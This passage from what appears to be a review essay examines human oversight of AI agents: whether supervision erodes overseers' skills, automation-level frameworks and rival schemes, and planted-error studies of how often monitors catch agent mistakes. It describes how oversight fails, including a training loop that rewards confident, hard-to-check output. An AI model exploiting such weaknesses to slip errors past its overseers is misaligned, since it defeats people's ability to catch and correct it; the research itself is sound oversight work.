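People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. A scientist who can't write a peak-fitting program can run one on simulated data whose peak widths she already knows. A safety expert could try a script on an instrument with a known fault. These checks require no programming, but they do require a case with a known answer, which someone new to the subject may not have or think to create.

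### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the subject, critical thinking and awareness of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by doing the work, but the agent now does most of it. Their abilities fade, so they are least ready to step in on the rare or difficult cases where they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an *irony of automation* in 1983.

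They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output of that kind, and the next users will find its errors harder to spot.

Their paper argues for a position and contains no new data. Some of the evidence it cites is weak support for a lasting loss of skill:

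- One early study found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who were using a language model to write essays. That may only mean that the task took less effort, and it doesn't show that they would miss more errors later.
- Developers report that supervising coding agents is tedious. Bored people may well check less, but they could still have the skill to check.
- The shortcuts that experienced developers described in interviews may not be new. Nobody had measured how the same developers checked code before they used agents.

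The earlier experiments and usage records don't settle the matter either. The Berlin students mostly kept their manual skills, but two hours with an aid is too short to rule out a slow decline. In Anthropic's hidden test, the drop in refusals late in a session looks more like tiredness, which a break might cure, than lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that with a search engine the user judges results, while with an agent she authorises actions as part of a longer plan. This is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it.

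To test the claim, a laboratory could plant comparable errors in the agent's reports when staff first get the agent and again six months later, and give the same reports to similar staff who don't use it. If only the agent's users caught fewer errors the second time, that would support the claim.

Some of the remedies in the paper are worth trying whether or not the claim is true. Staff could write down their own view before they see the agent's output, or regularly do the task without AI. The paper also recommends that whoever checks an output should not benefit from its approval. That would be a big change for a scientist who now checks the plot for her own paper.

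### What the framework can still describe

A researcher can still apply the levels and stages to a conversation with a language model if she classifies one turn at a time. If a scientist asks which of her X-ray files look damaged, the model is analysing information. If she asks it to choose a background range, it is selecting an action, and when she tells it to fit the peaks, it carries the action out. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy for software work and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which is nearly fifty years old.

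Complacency doesn't depend on the kind of machine either. It requires a tool that is usually right and a person with other things to do, and both are common in laboratories. The physicians who gave up correct answers after reading a language model's wrong ones made much the same mistake as the students who followed the false diagnosis.

This defence works better for describing the tools than for predicting who will catch an error. Suppose one version of an agent fits the peaks and returns the plot of widths, while a second version also draws each fitted curve over the measurements. Both do the same work at the same stage and report what they did. The scientist can spot a bad fit in seconds with the second version, but with the first she would have to open the files and redo the fits.

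The cost rule helps sort the failed assumptions. Reading output afterwards, alongside other duties, mostly raises *c*, the time and effort a check takes, and complacency theory already partly explains how people respond to that. Lacking an independent record or knowledge of the subject lowers *d*, the chance that a check finds the error. Even a scientist who isn't complacent will miss an error she has no means of seeing, so these two failures most weaken predictions based on levels of automation alone.

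### Rival schemes

Critics have objected to the concept of levels for years. According to EE World, Kaber's list of criticisms includes the claims that some levels should not be used and that levels "don't address the right design 'question'". Shneiderman quotes a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that found levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

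Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He instead puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, while playing the piano involves low automation and high control. A surgical robot can be high on both because it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates excessive automation, since its manual did not describe the automatic system involved in its crashes and pilots had no training in overriding it.

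An agent that fits forty files by itself, but shows each fit and lets the scientist move the background range, would also be high on both axes. This is an attractive design goal, but it is less developed as a prediction about monitoring, because Shneiderman argues from examples and because someone who can control an agent may still miss its errors. In He and colleagues' currency task, people who could approve or correct each action were no better at noticing the missing sale than people who could only watch.

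Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticise designers of human-robot teams for relying on levels of autonomy to judge the machine and divide up the work. They focus instead on interdependence, the ways in which the person and the machine need each other to do their parts. In the X-ray task, the agent needs the scientist to tell it which temperatures matter most, and she needs it to list the dropped files early enough for her to object. A designer who worked through the task this way would probably notice that the list was missing. But designers have to repeat the analysis for each new task, and it doesn't rank tools, so it doesn't predict in general which kinds staff will check less.

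Other schemes keep the levels but change what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes levels based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The labels are easy to confuse because schemes can use the same word for different roles. In a scheme based on the agent's role, a "consultant" is a level 2 AI that helps only when called on. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "consultant" is the user of a level 3 agent, which does the planning and asks the user for direction. The review also lists over-reliance as a risk for users of level 1 agents, so a low level doesn't guarantee careful checking.

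Feng and colleagues' roles describe what the person does, which is closer to monitoring than a description of the machine is. Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a user gives it approvals and rejections, then fuller guidance, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. However, the result depends on how well that user spots mistakes, which the procedure doesn't measure separately. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to stop approvers from approving everything.

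The table applies each scheme to one change, giving the scientist a complete log of the agent's run.

| Scheme | What it describes | Effect of adding the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels and stages | How much of each function the machine does | May move the agent from level 9 to level 8 |
| Shneiderman | Automation and human control, separately | Little change, since a log doesn't let her steer |
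| Johnson and colleagues | What the person and the machine need from each other | Meets one of her needs, if she can find the right entry |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | None, since she has the same role as before |

No known study shows that any of the three rivals predicts detection better than levels of automation do. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to testing the user's role. People who could edit the plan were roughly collaborators, those who only approved actions were approvers, and those who did neither were observers. Calibrated trust was almost the same in every group, so the user's role would have predicted it no better than the level of automation.

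The lack of data is an old problem. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed measurements of human performance that nobody had. A fair comparison of the schemes would give people the same agent with the same planted errors, and vary both their role and the evidence they could see. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence would matter more than the role, since access to logs and code raised the share of flaws found from 47 to 78 percent, but their auditor was a language model with no other work to do.
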